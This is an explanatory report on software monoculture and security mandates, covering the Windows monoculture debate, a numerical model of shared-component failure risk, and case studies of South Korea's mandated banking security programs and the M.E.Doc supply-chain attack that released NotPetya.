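# Software Monoculture, Security Mandates and AI Coding Assistants

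## What a software monoculture is and how security rules can create one

A software monoculture exists when many organisations depend on the same software component, so that one flaw or failure affects them all. The term comes from farming, where it means one crop variety planted over a wide area. The usual example is Ireland in the 1840s, where a single rot ruined field after field of genetically identical potatoes. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a 2002 letter to *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in which two biologists extended the comparison to computers, arguing that the dominance of Windows had made it easier to share data and also easier to spread viruses.

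A software monoculture is dangerous because it creates systemic risk, the risk that many organisations fail together and so do more harm than the same failures spread over time. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to a nearby hospital, but not if that hospital has lost its computers too. Either an attack or a mistake in a software update can cause simultaneous failures.

Governments and companies now push developers toward the same security products, AI coding assistants and safer programming languages. There are good reasons for most of these pushes, but they can also leave more organisations depending on the same component.

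### Standards, concentration and lock-in

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) defines a monoculture as an environment where most systems run "apparently identical software components for some or all services". The body of the paper is a workshop report by the Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider. The US Air Force requested the workshop in 2007, when it was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The definition includes systems that share components for only some services. Two firms can differ in nearly everything they run and still share one library, and a flaw in that library affects both.

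A monoculture is different from a common standard, though people often confuse the two. A standard is an agreement about an interface, such as the format of an email, and many different programs can follow it. Under *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011), the body that standardises internet protocols makes a protocol a full Internet Standard only when at least two independent implementations work together and are in wide use. Independent teams tend to make different mistakes, so a bug in one program is usually absent from the other. But a mistake in the standard itself will appear in every faithful implementation, which is why Schneider counts standards as a form of monoculture too.

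Software monoculture also differs from market concentration, which means having few sellers, because products from many sellers can share the same code. Chrome, Edge, Opera, Brave and Vivaldi come from five different companies, but all build on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code. In April 2026, a notice from a Taiwanese university, NTHU (2026), warned users of all five browsers about the same 21 flaws. Attackers were already using one of them, a bug in a graphics component called Dawn. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in Google Dawn* reports the same warning about shared exposure from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A regulator who counted brands would see a fairly competitive market, even though a single exploit could work against all five browsers.

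Lock-in, finally, means that leaving a supplier is difficult or expensive. A company with twenty years of records in a payroll program that nobody else uses is locked in, but it isn't part of a monoculture, because no other company shares the program's flaws. Lock-in keeps a monoculture in place even after everybody has noticed it.

### Four layers of shared software

Software that developers write with AI help rests on roughly four layers, and organisations can share components at any of them.

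The bottom layer is the programming language and its compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run. Some languages instead use an interpreter, which runs the code directly. A bank and a weather service that both write their software in Python very probably use the same interpreter, CPython.

Developers also download packages, which are pieces of ready-made code, from registries such as npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust. Two unrelated online shops may use the same npm package to format dates. Packages pull in other packages, so a developer can depend on code they didn't choose.

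Coding assistants, AI tools that do anything from completing a line of code to finishing a whole programming task, are a newer layer. If a developer asks for a login page without naming a library, the assistant's code will still include one, which is its default choice. Developers at unrelated firms who type similar requests can end up with the same library. Rival assistants can also run on the same model. For example, GitHub Copilot and Cursor have both offered Anthropic's Claude models.

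The last layer is the cloud hosting that finished software runs on and the security products that protect it. In July 2024, a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security product crashed Windows machines at airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

Variety at one layer does not guarantee variety at the next. A company can license coding assistants from three vendors, and all three may still write code that downloads the same package.

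### Memory errors and memory-safe languages

Much of the official pressure on developers concerns one family of bugs. Suppose a program written in C sets aside an eight-byte block of memory, called a buffer, for a user's first name. Someone enters "Christopher", which has eleven letters. C adds a zero byte to mark the end, so the name takes up twelve bytes. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the program copies all twelve, and the last four overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer.

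The neighbouring memory might hold something harmless, or it might hold a value that records whether the user is an administrator, or the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who works out the memory layout can enter a "name" that overflows and replaces that data with a value they chose, and in the worst case take over the machine.

A memory-safe language is one that by default prevents errors such as reading or writing outside the memory a program was given. Rust, Go, Java, C#, Swift and Python are examples. In the case above, the language would either make the buffer big enough or check the position of each write and stop the program at the ninth byte. Such languages also prevent use after free, a related bug in which a program keeps using memory after giving it back. The Dawn flaw was a use after free, and so was a flaw in Chrome's XML component that Google patched in November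 2026. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting the XML flaw.

*It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) reports that these bugs account for around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and comparable core software, and that this share has been consistent for over two decades. Code audits and automated testing have not brought the rate down, which is a strong case for changing the tools instead of asking programmers to be more careful.

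Memory-safe languages have two limitations. First, they often depend on unsafe ones. Watson and colleagues point out that the runtimes of Java, JavaScript and Python, the supporting programs that code in those languages needs to run, are often written in C or C++ or depend heavily on them. Second, when the language catches a memory error, the program stops. That is far better than letting an attacker take control of it, but if ten thousand organisations run the same program and receive the same bad input, it stops for all of them. Watson and colleagues rightly list the CrowdStrike outage among the harms of memory-safety problems, but the memory error explains only why a single machine crashed. Many machines crashed together because they ran the same product.

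### How a push becomes a shared component

In this report, a security mandate is anything that pushes many parties toward the same security choice. Mandates come in four strengths.

The strongest kind of security rule is law, including binding orders to public bodies. For example, US federal agencies must patch every flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. iTnews' *Exploited Google Chrome zero-days added to US must-patch list* describes one addition to the catalogue. A procurement condition, such as the Air Force's desktop rule, binds only those who want to sell to a particular buyer, though it differs less from law if the buyer is large enough. Official guidance binds nobody, even when it carries a deadline. In December 2023, for example, CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies abroad published a document urging software makers to publish plans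 for moving to memory-safe code. A company order covers one firm. A bank's head of technology, for example, might tell every team to use one approved coding assistant.

Guidance can produce a monoculture even though anyone can ignore it, because most organisations already want to standardise and guidance mainly influences what they standardise on. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with the security researcher Dan Geer, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft explained that firms settle on one kind of hardware and software because buying, running and maintaining several costs more. He noted that an airline does not fly as many aircraft types as it can just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them.

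Fear of blame also pushes organisations toward the same choices. Watson and colleagues observe in the magazine version of their article that vendors who neglect memory safety can truthfully say they follow current industry best practice. Presumably, once an agency publishes a list of good choices, a manager who picks from it can use the same defence if something goes wrong, but has to justify picking anything unusual. Insurers and auditors can make the list more binding without new legislation.

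Whether a security rule creates a monoculture depends heavily on its wording. The Air Force named a vendor and nearly exact versions, leaving no room for alternatives. An outcome-based rule states the security result and lets the developer choose the tool. Watson and colleagues favour such rules, giving the example of a buyer who asks for "strong memory safety". A bidder could meet that requirement by using Rust, or by keeping its C and C++ code and running it on CHERI, a processor design whose hardware catches memory errors. Every bidder could still choose Rust because it is easier to hire for, and the alternatives would still need funding even though the rule permits them.

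### The 2003 paper on Windows

The modern debate began on 24 September 2003, when seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) through the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in the antitrust fights of the 1990s. The specialists said the group had not paid them. *CyberInsecurity* argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was a security problem in itself, whatever the quality of the code. It cited estimates that Windows made up 94 percent of consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002, or over 97 percent by another count.

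They argued that worms such as Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had spread fast because their targets were so predictable. Spare machines help against random breakdowns, but they help against a worm only if they don't share the flaw it exploits. They also expected that customers would not diversify on their own, because Microsoft had tied its Office programs to Windows through interfaces that competitors could not use, so leaving one meant leaving both.

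Geer and colleagues proposed limiting each operating system to 50 percent of the installed base in any critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on other systems on equal terms. They saw little value in splitting the company, because that would replace one monopoly with two.

Parts of the paper were shaky even then. It suggested that Microsoft's systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competitors', but it got that figure by roughly squaring estimates that the code was four to six times as large, using a rule of thumb about complexity, rather than by counting flaws. Its warning about "trusted computing" was sharper but drew less notice, and is an early version of the worry about security mandates. Microsoft was then planning to use cryptography to control which programs could communicate with each other, and the paper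 warned that this could produce the tightest lock-in yet in the name of protecting users from viruses.

Fisher (2003) reported in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* that Geer lost his job at @stake, a security consultancy that had worked closely with Microsoft, after the paper came out. The consultancy denied that Microsoft had applied any pressure. A Microsoft spokesman complained that the paper listed the problems of monoculture but none of its advantages.

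Bruce Schneier (not Cornell's Schneider), one of the seven authors, later conceded much of that in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, which is why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Storm is a slightly odd example, since it spread largely by tricking people into opening email attachments. His other objections are harder to dismiss. He argued that running two systems takes more money and expertise, and that one system locked down by experts is safer than two configured by amateurs. Two systems also offer little diversity compared with South America's hundreds of potato varieties, and on that view the 50 percent cap would have added little protection.

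Windows' share has since fallen considerably without a cap. Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) puts it at 56.55 percent of worldwide desktop use in June 2026, though this measure is not strictly comparable with the 2003 sales figure. A critical industry where Windows had that average share would still exceed the proposed cap.

The Air Force workshop had meanwhile concluded, in contrast to the 2003 paper, that the monoculture should go ahead. Schneider reasons that many break-ins exploit badly configured machines, and that one expertly built configuration on every desktop removes most of those openings. But a flaw in the software itself then exposes every desktop. To reduce that risk, the report recommends artificial diversity, meaning automatic random changes to how each copy of a program is laid out in memory, so that an attack written for one copy tends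 to crash the next instead of taking control of it. Mixed systems are also vulnerable, because where machines on a network trust each other, an attacker needs to break into only the weakest, and a more varied network offers more potential weak points. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, later argued that the conventional warning about monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". Their argument relies on the belief that configuration mistakes were the main way in, but the workshop had no data on whether they were.

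The Air Force was also deciding for itself, and it would bear most of the damage if its desktops all failed. A software company that adopts the recommended language, or a hospital that installs the recommended security product, gets the whole benefit of a safer choice but bears only a small part of the harm when everyone who made that choice fails at the same time. Each organization can therefore be right to choose as it does, and their choices together can still leave society worse off.

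## How shared components turn separate failures into simultaneous ones

Whether pushing organisations toward one product leaves society worse off depends on how much safer that product is than the ones it replaces, and on how much more harm results when a thousand organisations fail at once instead of at different times.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 organisations each need a firewall. In the first case, they split evenly among ten products that fail independently, each with a 5% chance per year of a flaw that affects all its users. In the second case, an agency recommends a single, much better product, and all 1,000 organisations adopt it. Its yearly chance of such a flaw, p, is 0.5%. The tenfold gap in quality is a generous assumption in favour of standardising.

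In an average year, the ten products lead to 10 × 0.05 × 100 = 50 victims, while the shared product leads to 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.

When the shared product fails, every organisation fails, so the chance of losing at least half of them in one year is 0.5%. With ten products, at least five have to fail in the same year. The chance that five particular products fail and the other five do not is 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 2.4 in ten million. There are 252 ways to pick the five, which gives 0.0061%, and including six or more failures raises the total to about 0.0064%. The shared product is therefore about 80 times more likely to cause at least half of the organisations to fail in a year.

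At least one of the ten products fails in 40% of years, while the shared product fails once in 200 years on average. Anyone who judges by recent experience will nearly always prefer the shared product.

### When damage grows faster than the number of victims

A thousand simultaneous failures often do more than ten times the harm of a hundred, so the shared product's much lower average number of failures doesn't settle whether it does less harm. Suppose the victims need outside specialists, who can restore ten organisations a day. With 100 victims, the queue lasts ten days and the average wait is five, so the organisations lose 500 working days in total. With 1,000 victims, the queue lasts 100 days and the average wait is 50, so they lose 50,000. In this example, the lost time grows with the square of the number of victims.

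Damage can grow even faster, as the cube of the number of organizations down, if the harm from each lost day also rises in proportion to that number, as when hospitals have nowhere to send their patients.

Suppose damage equals the number of victims raised to the power *a*. At *a* = 2, the shared product causes average annual damage of 0.005 × 1,000² = 5,000. For the ten products, the number that fail in a year has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.475, so its square averages 0.475 + 0.5² = 0.725, and the average damage is 0.725 × 100² = 7,250. The shared product is still better. At *a* = 3, it causes about four times as much damage as the ten products, 5 million against about 1.27 million. The two options are equal at about *a* = 2.2. These calculations treat all failures in a year as simultaneous, which slightly overstates the damage from the ten products. If their failures came months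 apart and each repair queue cleared before the next one formed, the two options would be equal at exactly *a* = 2.

How much safer the shared product has to be depends on *a*. At *a* = 1, any improvement on 5% is enough. At *a* = 2, the product has to be about seven times safer than the ones it replaces, and at *a* = 3, about 40 times. In *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, written for the EU's financial markets regulator, Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021) modelled firms that move to the same few cloud providers and found a similar condition. For the move to reduce the overall risk, the providers "need to be significantly more resilient than firms" (quoted in Investment Executive).

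Watson and colleagues put memory errors at around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities, so a product that lost all its memory errors and changed in no other way would be roughly three times safer. That falls short of the seven times needed to justify moving everybody onto one product at *a* = 2. But memory safety doesn't require a single product. If all ten makers switched languages, all ten products would get safer and the organisations would still be spread across them. The products would then share a compiler and some libraries, however, and a flaw in any of these could affect all ten at once.

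### Failures that separate products have in common

The case for ten products relies heavily on the assumption that they fail independently. If that were strictly true, the chance of all ten failing in one year would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, which is too low to be credible for software. Bessani, Obelheiro and colleagues note in *On the Effects of Diversity on Intrusion Tolerance* that the security gains of systems built to survive break-ins depend directly on the assumption of independence.

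Safety engineers use the term "common-cause failures" for failures of several systems that share one origin. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 US nuclear reactor study. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a shared cause and the rest to causes specific to that component. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes that whenever the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails.

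If β is 10% for the ten firewalls, each has a 4.5% yearly chance of failing on its own and a 0.5% chance of failing together with the other nine, for example because of a bug in an encryption library that all ten makers use. The chance of total failure rises from one in ten trillion to 0.5%, the same as for the shared product. The ten products still produce about ten times as many victims in an average year, so they now do worse than the shared product at *a* = 1, *a* = 2 and *a* = 3.

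The best measurements for judging whether 10% is realistic come from a different field. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and shared. The industry's data handbook assumed a β of 5 to 7% for valves, detectors and sensors, but the records indicated 11 to 20%. In the firewall example at *a* = 3, ten products are better than one shared product if β is below about 8%, so replacing the handbook's figures with the measured ones would make the shared product the better choice.

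That comparison is unfavorable to diversity, because the valves in a group do the same job in the same weather with the same maintenance crew, and Hauge and colleagues counted an event as shared even if it didn't affect the whole group. Firewalls from ten separate companies ought to have less in common, but they may not. The number of brands is a poor guide to how much products share. For browsers built on Chromium, β for flaws in the engine is close to 100%. Experiments have also found that separately written programs share some mistakes even when they share no code.

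### How many alternatives, and how good

Critics of the 2003 paper on Windows objected that a choice of ten products was unrealistic. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organisation used machines from ten vendors, any one flaw would put about 10% of them at risk. But he pointed out that nobody could find more than three real alternatives among desktop operating systems, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". Schneier later agreed that having two products is little better than having one.

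The example partly supports them. If three products replace the ten, each with a third of the users and a 5% yearly risk, the chance of losing at least half of the organisations is about 0.7%, higher than the shared product's 0.5%. At *a* = 3, the three products also do more damage than the shared one.

But the objection fails if the alternatives are good. Three independent products, each as safe as the shared one, would cut the chance of losing half the organisations from 0.5% to about 0.007%, and the damage at *a* = 3 by nearly nine tenths. Compared with ten mediocre products, three good ones produce a tenth of the victims and less than half the damage at *a* = 3, and are only slightly more likely to take down half the organisations at once. Diversity does badly in these calculations mostly because of the poor quality of the alternatives, which money can improve.

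Local differences between machines change this comparison little, although Schneier was also right that they keep an attack from reaching every machine. If a flaw affects only a third of a product's users, damage falls by the same factor whether the organisations use one product or ten, so at *a* = 3 the shared product is still four times worse. Local differences also don't protect against a faulty update that the vendor sends to every customer.

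The choice need not be all or nothing either. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) works this out for farmers who take advice from one of two AI models. Let r₁ be the expected error of the better model and r₂ that of the worse one, let ρ measure how strongly errors go together among users of the same model, and let λ be the weight that society puts on errors that coincide. With many users, moving some of them to the worse model reduces the total loss if

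λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁).

If the worse model has ten times the error of the better one and ρ is 1, everyone should use the better model unless λ exceeds 4.5. According to the paper, the reason to diversify can also disappear if the two models tend to err together, which is the common-cause problem again.

The same thing happens with the firewalls. If 900 organisations stay on the shared product and 100 use an independent one that is ten times worse, the average number of victims nearly doubles, from 5 to 9.5, but damage falls by 8% at *a* = 2 and by 25% at *a* = 3. The table compares all the arrangements, with the damage of the single shared product set to 1.

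| Arrangement | Average victims a year | Chance of losing at least half | Damage at *a* = 2 | Damage at *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared product, 0.5% risk | 5 | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Ten independent products, 5% each | 50 | 0.006% | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| Ten products, 5% each, a tenth of failures shared | about 50 | 0.5% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Three independent products, 5% each | 50 | 0.7% | 3.7 | 1.45 |
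| Three independent products, 0.5% each | 5 | 0.007% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 900 users on the shared product, 100 on a 5% one | 9.5 | 0.5% | 0.92 | 0.75 |

In the last arrangement, the hundred organisations each run ten times the risk of the other nine hundred for everybody else's benefit, and few would volunteer to do so. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar conflict among banks, where the portfolio that is safest for each bank can make it more likely that many of them fail together.

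### Which attacks a monoculture stops

The Air Force workshop report by Schneider and Birman splits p, which has so far been a single number, by who made the mistake. Configuration attacks exploit errors by the administrator or user who set up the machine. Technology attacks exploit errors by the people who wrote the software. Trust attacks exploit a network designer's assumptions about which machines can safely trust each other.

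A monoculture helps against configuration attacks but makes technology attacks worse. The firewall example is about technology attacks, and the gap between 5% and 0.5% is roughly the gain one would hope for from better configuration and code together.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider base their case on how attackers react. An attacker has no reason to look for subtle programming errors while badly configured machines are easy to find. Once a standard configuration closes that route, attackers turn to the software itself, where the monoculture is weakest. So p will not stay at 0.5% just because it was 0.5% before everyone switched. A product with a thousand users is also a more tempting target than one with a hundred. They propose pairing the monoculture with the random memory layouts that the workshop had recommended.

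This is good advice against theft and takeover, but much weaker against simultaneous failure, because an attack that fails to take control can still crash the software. If an attacker sends the same malicious input to all 1,000 organisations, the attacker gains control of none of them, but all of their firewalls may still go down. According to the workshop report, the protection also works only with some probability, the memory dump left by a crash can reveal the secret layout, and the method did not cover interpreted languages at the time.

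Diversity can backfire against trust attacks. If a single organisation runs all ten firewalls on one internal network whose machines trust each other, an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them, and the chance that at least one has a flaw is 40% a year, instead of the 5% for a single firewall. Schneier also writes that a diverse network is vulnerable to attacks on any of its components. *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (2014) modelled and simulated defences that switch a system from one platform to another over time, and found that they stop some attacks and make others easier.

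### Uniform inside a firm, varied between firms

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing variety within one organisation with variety between organisations. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes internal correlation, the tendency of machines within one firm to fail together, from global correlation, the tendency of separate firms to fail together. An insider attack has high internal and low global correlation, because a resentful employee can wreck one company's systems without affecting others. A Windows worm such as Blaster has high correlation of both kinds.

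In the firewall example, each organisation runs one product throughout, but different organisations choose different products. Each organisation's experts can therefore still maintain a single configuration, and an attacker inside its network finds no extra weak points. Schneier's "minimum" argument and the workshop's warning about trust attacks apply mainly to firms that mix products internally, so they support standardising within a company but not across an entire industry.

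In Böhme and Kataria's companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), internal correlation influences whether a firm wants insurance, and global correlation influences what the insurer charges. When many firms claim at once, premiums from the others may not cover the losses. Insurance should therefore suit the insider attack much better than the worm. Böhme and Kataria also estimated both correlations using data from decoy computers set up to record attacks, but gave only rough ranges.

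In a large group of firms, even a small global correlation can greatly increase the variance of the number of victims. The standard formula in such models multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of firms and ρ here is the correlation between any two of them. With 1,000 firms, a ρ of 0.01 makes the variance about eleven times larger.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how sharing a base model affects the capital a firm would have to hold against mistakes by AI agents that handle money. A single agent needs $2,245. With 256 independent agents, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the figure falls to $153 each. With 256 agents built on the same base model, it levels off at $782 each, about five times as much. These figures are theoretical and nobody has observed such losses. The size of the gap depends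 on how strongly the agents' errors are assumed to be correlated.

An insurer that makes every client install the same approved product thus reduces the chance of each claim but raises the chance that many clients will claim at once. For cloud outages, Lopez and Nkameni (2026) suggest the opposite approach in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*. They propose that insurers balance their customers across cloud providers, much as they already avoid insuring too many houses on one flood plain.

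Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011) make the management version of the argument in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*. They consider a firm choosing between one software configuration and two. Some attacks work only on the first, some only on the second, and some on both. The more flaws the two share, the more often they fail together. If attacks on the two are equally frequent and a tenth of the attacks on each also work on the other, about 5% of all attacks can reach every machine. The paper proves that when the two face comparable attack rates, running both gives a less risky spread of losses, which any risk-averse manager would prefer.

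An earlier working paper, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, goes further. It argues that while spreading money over several shares makes returns steadier without changing the average, spreading machines over several kinds of software also lowers the average loss, because simultaneous failures take longer to repair when they queue, as described earlier. Even a firm with no dislike of risk can therefore gain from variety. But the proof requires the products to have comparable attack rates, and an official recommendation usually exists because somebody thinks one product is much better than the rest.

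### Patching, recovery and contagion

These calculations assume that a flaw hits every user. In practice, some users install the patch before an attacker reaches them, and Schneier lists fast patching among the reasons worms miss most machines. A shared product has an advantage here because one team writes one fix, whereas a flaw common to ten products needs ten fixes, and users of the slowest vendor wait longest. The drawback is that a faulty update sent through the same system can break software at a thousand organisations overnight.

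Recovery varies as well. Lopez and Nkameni divide a cloud customer's loss into the time before its backup plan starts, the rest of the outage, and the time to get back to normal once the service returns. If an outage lasts three days and recovery takes two more, a firm with no backup loses the equivalent of four full days' business, since the loss shrinks steadily during recovery. A firm whose backup starts after one day and then prevents 60% of the loss loses only 2.2 days' worth. Good backups can reduce the harm from a shared failure without anyone changing products, but they have to be separate from the systems they protect. When a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers found that their backups had been in the same building. Lopez and Nkameni's model treats each customer's recovery time as independent of the others', so it leaves out the wait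 for specialists when many customers need them at once, and it probably understates the damage from a very large outage.

Having ten products does little good if their users all depend on each other, because failures can then spread from one organisation to another. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) lists this contagion separately from isolated failures and from failures through shared software, and the firewall sums include only failures through shared software. If every victim also brings down one organisation that uses a different product, perhaps a customer that cannot work without the victim, three failed products are enough to stop more than half of the thousand organisations. The chance of three or more failures in a year is about 1.2%, more than twice the 0.5% chance that the shared product fails.

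None of these models has been tested much against real losses. *Cyberinsurance pricing models*, a review of the field, calls the level of empirical support "egregiously low". Lopez and Nkameni note that insurers have seen few catastrophes of this kind apart from the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. A good track record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a shared product has a 90% chance of going 20 years without a disaster if its true yearly risk is 0.5%, and still a 67% chance if the risk is 2%. At 2%, it does more damage than the ten independent products even at *a* = 2.

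## Past rules that put the same security software on everyone's machine

Large simultaneous failures are rare, so most of the evidence about them comes from individual cases. In South Korea, Ukraine and the United States, a rule or the pressure to comply with one helped spread a kind of software that later became the route for an attack or the source of an outage. The Ukrainian program handled taxes rather than security, but it reached businesses in a similar way. Rules played the largest part in South Korea, a smaller part in Ukraine, and the smallest in the CrowdStrike outage.

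### South Korea's banking programs

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) traces the South Korean programs to a 1999 law that gave electronic signatures the same force as handwritten ones if they came with a certificate from a nationally designated authority. From 2002, customers needed such a certificate for online banking and much online shopping. The certificate was a file on the customer's computer, and browsers normally stop websites from reading such files. Banks got around this with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page run ordinary Windows programs but worked only in Internet Explorer.

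South Korea also developed its own encryption method, SEED, and required banks and public bodies to use it. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) links this closed system to worries about limits on the strength of encryption in the 1990s. It found that almost everyone in the country used Internet Explorer as a result, a browser monoculture that was a side effect of rules about signatures and encryption.

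In the country's first online bank hack, in 2005, a thief used a keylogger, a program that secretly records keystrokes, to steal a certificate's password and then take money from the victim's account. The government responded in 2006 by making security programs, including tools to block intruders and keyloggers, compulsory for online banking.

The programs probably don't help much. The security researcher Wladimir Palant points out in *South Korea's banking security intermediate conclusions* (2023) that one of them, AhnLab Safe Transaction, is active only while the customer is on a banking site. Computers usually pick up malware elsewhere, so the program starts too late to prevent the infection. Yun and colleagues have a similar objection to the anti-keyloggers. An attacker with enough control over a computer to record keystrokes can probably also control the browser and read the password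 there.

Yun and colleagues tested seven programs that the largest banks required. They examined how the programs behaved, took the code apart, and fed some of them malformed input to make them crash. They found 19 flaws, with at least one in every program. One program had flaws that let a malicious website take over the computer. Two anti-keyloggers could themselves record what the user typed, even in other programs. One of them also contained a secret key that an attacker could extract and use to impersonate any website, including Google's, to every computer that had ever had the program installed, even if the user had since uninstalled it.

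Only five of the 19 flaws were memory errors, so rewriting the programs in a memory-safe language would have left most of them unfixed. Many of the others came from the programs' basic design, which gives web pages powers that browsers withhold.

In a survey of 400 people, matched by age and gender to the country's internet users, 97% of those who banked online had installed the programs, and the other 3% weren't sure whether they had. Of all the respondents, 59% said they didn't understand what the programs did.

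Most people also had several of these programs. Yun and colleagues checked the computers of 48 volunteers, nearly all in their twenties, and found an average of nine, with 24 on one machine. Each institution chooses its own set, so customers of several institutions can end up with all of their programs. South Korea had many suppliers, but the variety gave little protection because each extra program gave attackers another possible way in.

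SC Media's *Websites requiring security software downloads opened door to supply chain attack* describes a campaign that the security company ESET attributed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The attackers broke into South Korean websites that required visitors to install security software, and used the sites to deliver malware. People who are used to installing whatever their bank tells them to are easy targets for this kind of attack.

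In 2023, attackers exploited flaws in the programs themselves. Yun and colleagues write that these attacks compromised 61 institutions and over 10 million computers, but the 10 million figure is probably a misreading. The Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking... 'Gongdong Injeungseo' Inisafe (Comprehensive)* reports that South Korea's intelligence service estimated that INISAFE, one of the exploited programs, was installed on more than 10 million computers. If so, the attackers could have reached that many computers, but they probably broke into far fewer.

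### Why the programs outlived the rule

The government dropped the legal requirement in 2015, partly because foreigners couldn't get the certificates and partly because Microsoft was abandoning ActiveX. Suppliers then rebuilt the programs as ordinary applications that run in the background and exchange messages with web pages, and banks kept requiring them. When Yun and colleagues checked 17 large banks, 13 told customers that they had to install the programs, and 11 of those blocked logins without them. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) reports that many shops and government services still relied on the old technology in 2017, requiring software that its makers no longer supported.

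One reason is that the banks had built their websites around the programs. When Yun and colleagues reported the keystroke-recording flaw, the suppliers admitted the design was at fault but said they couldn't remove the feature because existing services relied on it, so they restricted access to it instead. Another supplier's first fix for a different flaw blocked the address the researchers had used in their demonstration, but not the addresses a real attacker would use.

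The people who suffer from the programs also don't choose them. *TouchEn nxKey the keylogging anti-keylogger solution* (Palant, 2023) examines a program whose browser extension had more than 10 million users, the highest number that Google's extension store displays, and an average rating of 1.3 stars out of 5. A product that unpopular would normally lose its customers, but this supplier's customers are the banks. Account holders couldn't easily avoid the programs by switching banks, because most of the big banks required them. Fear of blame presumably matters too, since a bank that dropped the programs shortly before a large theft would have to justify its decision.

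A practice may also be harder to end once many companies have made it part of their policies. Yun and colleagues compare South Korea with China, which in 2009 withdrew an order to use a named program, Green Dam Youth Escort, after flaws in it became known. China had only one order to withdraw, but by 2015 dozens of South Korean institutions had rules of their own, and repealing the law changed none of them.

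The government has since tried again. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that the president's National Security Office planned to restrict the software that banks and public bodies force on consumers. *은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로* ("Bank security programs are a route for hackers"; 임, 2026) reports that a lawmaker told a parliamentary hearing on 22 October 2026 that 9 of 19 banks still required the programs. That is a smaller share than Yun and colleagues found, though the two counts cover different sets of banks. The lawmaker also said that a recently breached bank had 22 flaws in servers connected to one of the programs, but nobody has confirmed that these led to the breach. The head of the financial regulator promised to discuss improvements with other agencies.

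The rule caused nearly all of the concentration in South Korea. Banks in most other countries faced the same thieves but never made their customers install similar software. The programs' continued use since 2015 doesn't weaken that conclusion, because the websites, suppliers and habits that keep them in place all developed under the old law.

### M.E.Doc and NotPetya

Businesses in Ukraine had to send reports to the tax office, and most used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to do it. The program had about 400,000 customers, or roughly 90% of the country's firms, according to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia. Talos, Cisco's security research team, put the share at 80%, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Nyetya sanctions and taxes* (2017).

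In April 2017, attackers used an administrator's stolen login details to get into the servers of the company that made M.E.Doc. According to iTnews' *Petya attackers expected to return via new vector*, they sent out at least three updates containing a back door, which let them spy on customers and run code on their computers. On 27 June they used M.E.Doc to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. Once inside a company, it spread across the internal network on its own, so multinationals with a small office in Ukraine could lose computers all over the world.

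Cisco's *The MeDoc Connection* reports that Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. The White House later put the total damage at over $10 billion, and the Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its own losses at $200 million to $300 million. If M.E.Doc had 400,000 customers, the confirmed Ukrainian victims were about 0.5% of them. Even if the real number was several times higher, most customers escaped, and the attack was still one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history.

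Tax law only partly explains why M.E.Doc was so widespread. If 80 to 90% of firms used it, the other 10 to 20% must have managed without it, so it was not strictly compulsory, although it is often described that way. The law created a need for some way of filing, and M.E.Doc's popularity probably then helped it spread further, since accountants knew it and could change employers without retraining. The state came to depend on it too, and Ukraine extended the deadline for tax returns after police seized the company's servers.

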